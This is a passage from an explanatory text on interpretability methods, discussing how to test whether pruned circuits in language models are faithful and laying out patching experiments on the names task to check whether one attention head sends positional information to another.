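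Gao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. In their account, the model closes nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. A very long list should dilute that average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, also as predicted.

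The replication shows that pruning can produce a small, readable circuit for something the model doesn't do. The predicted mistakes are therefore much stronger evidence than a circuit's size or clarity, because they concern the full model's behaviour on inputs not used in the pruning. The replication doesn't show that the circuits for quotation marks or brackets are wrong, because it used different models and replaced removed nodes with zeros, which made its circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. Gao and colleagues say that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that full confidence would take a stricter one.

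Edge scores are less prone to this problem because they come from the intact model and involve no training towards a right answer. Edge Pruning does train its masks, but it trains them to match the full model's predictions, which should rule out the nonsense task. It could still select a rule that matches the model only on the training prompts. A researcher who tries many thresholds and scoring methods and keeps the circuit with the best faithfulness score could also end up with such a rule.

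### Testing one claim

One claim about a mechanism might be that head A sends the name's position to head B. On the names task, A could be one of the heads that detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and B could be one of the four heads that steer attention away from "John". B works at the final token, attends mostly to the second "John" and copies information from there. The edge for this claim therefore runs from A into B's value input at the second "John".

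A high score for this edge, or a large exact effect with three unrelated names as the corrupted input, would show that A sends B something useful, but not that the useful part is the position, because the corrupted prompt changes the names too. The following tests separate the effect of the position from the effect of the names. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and each test changes only the signal from A to B, except where noted in the table.

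| Intervention | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the signal from a prompt with the order reversed: "When John and Mary went to the store, John…" | The logit difference falls | No change, even with the other senders corrupted |
| Take it from a prompt with a different name in the same position: "When Mary and Peter went to the store, Peter…" | Little change | A large fall, which suggests that A sends the name itself |
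| Repeat the first test and record the copying heads' attention | Attention moves from "Mary" to "John" | The logit difference falls but attention stays the same |
| Take every signal into B's value input from the reversed prompt, then restore only A's | The logit difference partly recovers | No recovery |
| Repeat the first test with heads that have no known role in the task in place of A | Much smaller effects | Similar effects |

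Wang and colleagues found four heads that supply this kind of information: two that detect duplicates and two induction heads. A is only one of the four, so changing its signal in the first test may have little effect if the other three still send the right position. A researcher should therefore repeat the test with the other three already sending the wrong position.

"Position" is also ambiguous. A might send the place of the first "John" in the prompt, its distance from the second "John", or only that "John" was the second name. Adding words to the prompt can distinguish these possibilities. Taking the signal from "When Mary and her old friend John went to the store, John…" changes the place of the first "John" but not the distance or the order. Taking it from "When Mary and John went to the big new store, John…" changes only the distance. If neither signal has an effect but one from a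 prompt with the names reversed does, A probably sends the order of the names.

Wang and colleagues have already done part of this work by replacing the outputs of the duplicate-detecting and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the position was different. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the four steering heads themselves. With a different name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. This is strong evidence that, as a group, these heads send information about position rather than the name. But the experiment changed each head's whole output, so it doesn't show how much of that information travels along the edge from one particular head A to one particular head B. They identified the connections into the steering heads in a separate experiment, which changed all the information about the names at once. To support the claim as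 worded, a test would have to combine the two experiments by sending only the altered position along only the edge from A to B.

Wang and colleagues also predicted that if the model finds the answer by avoiding names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The model now scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The result supports the general account of duplicate detection, though they admit that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. It gives little support to the claim about A and B, since the model would make the same mistake if the information reached B from any other head.
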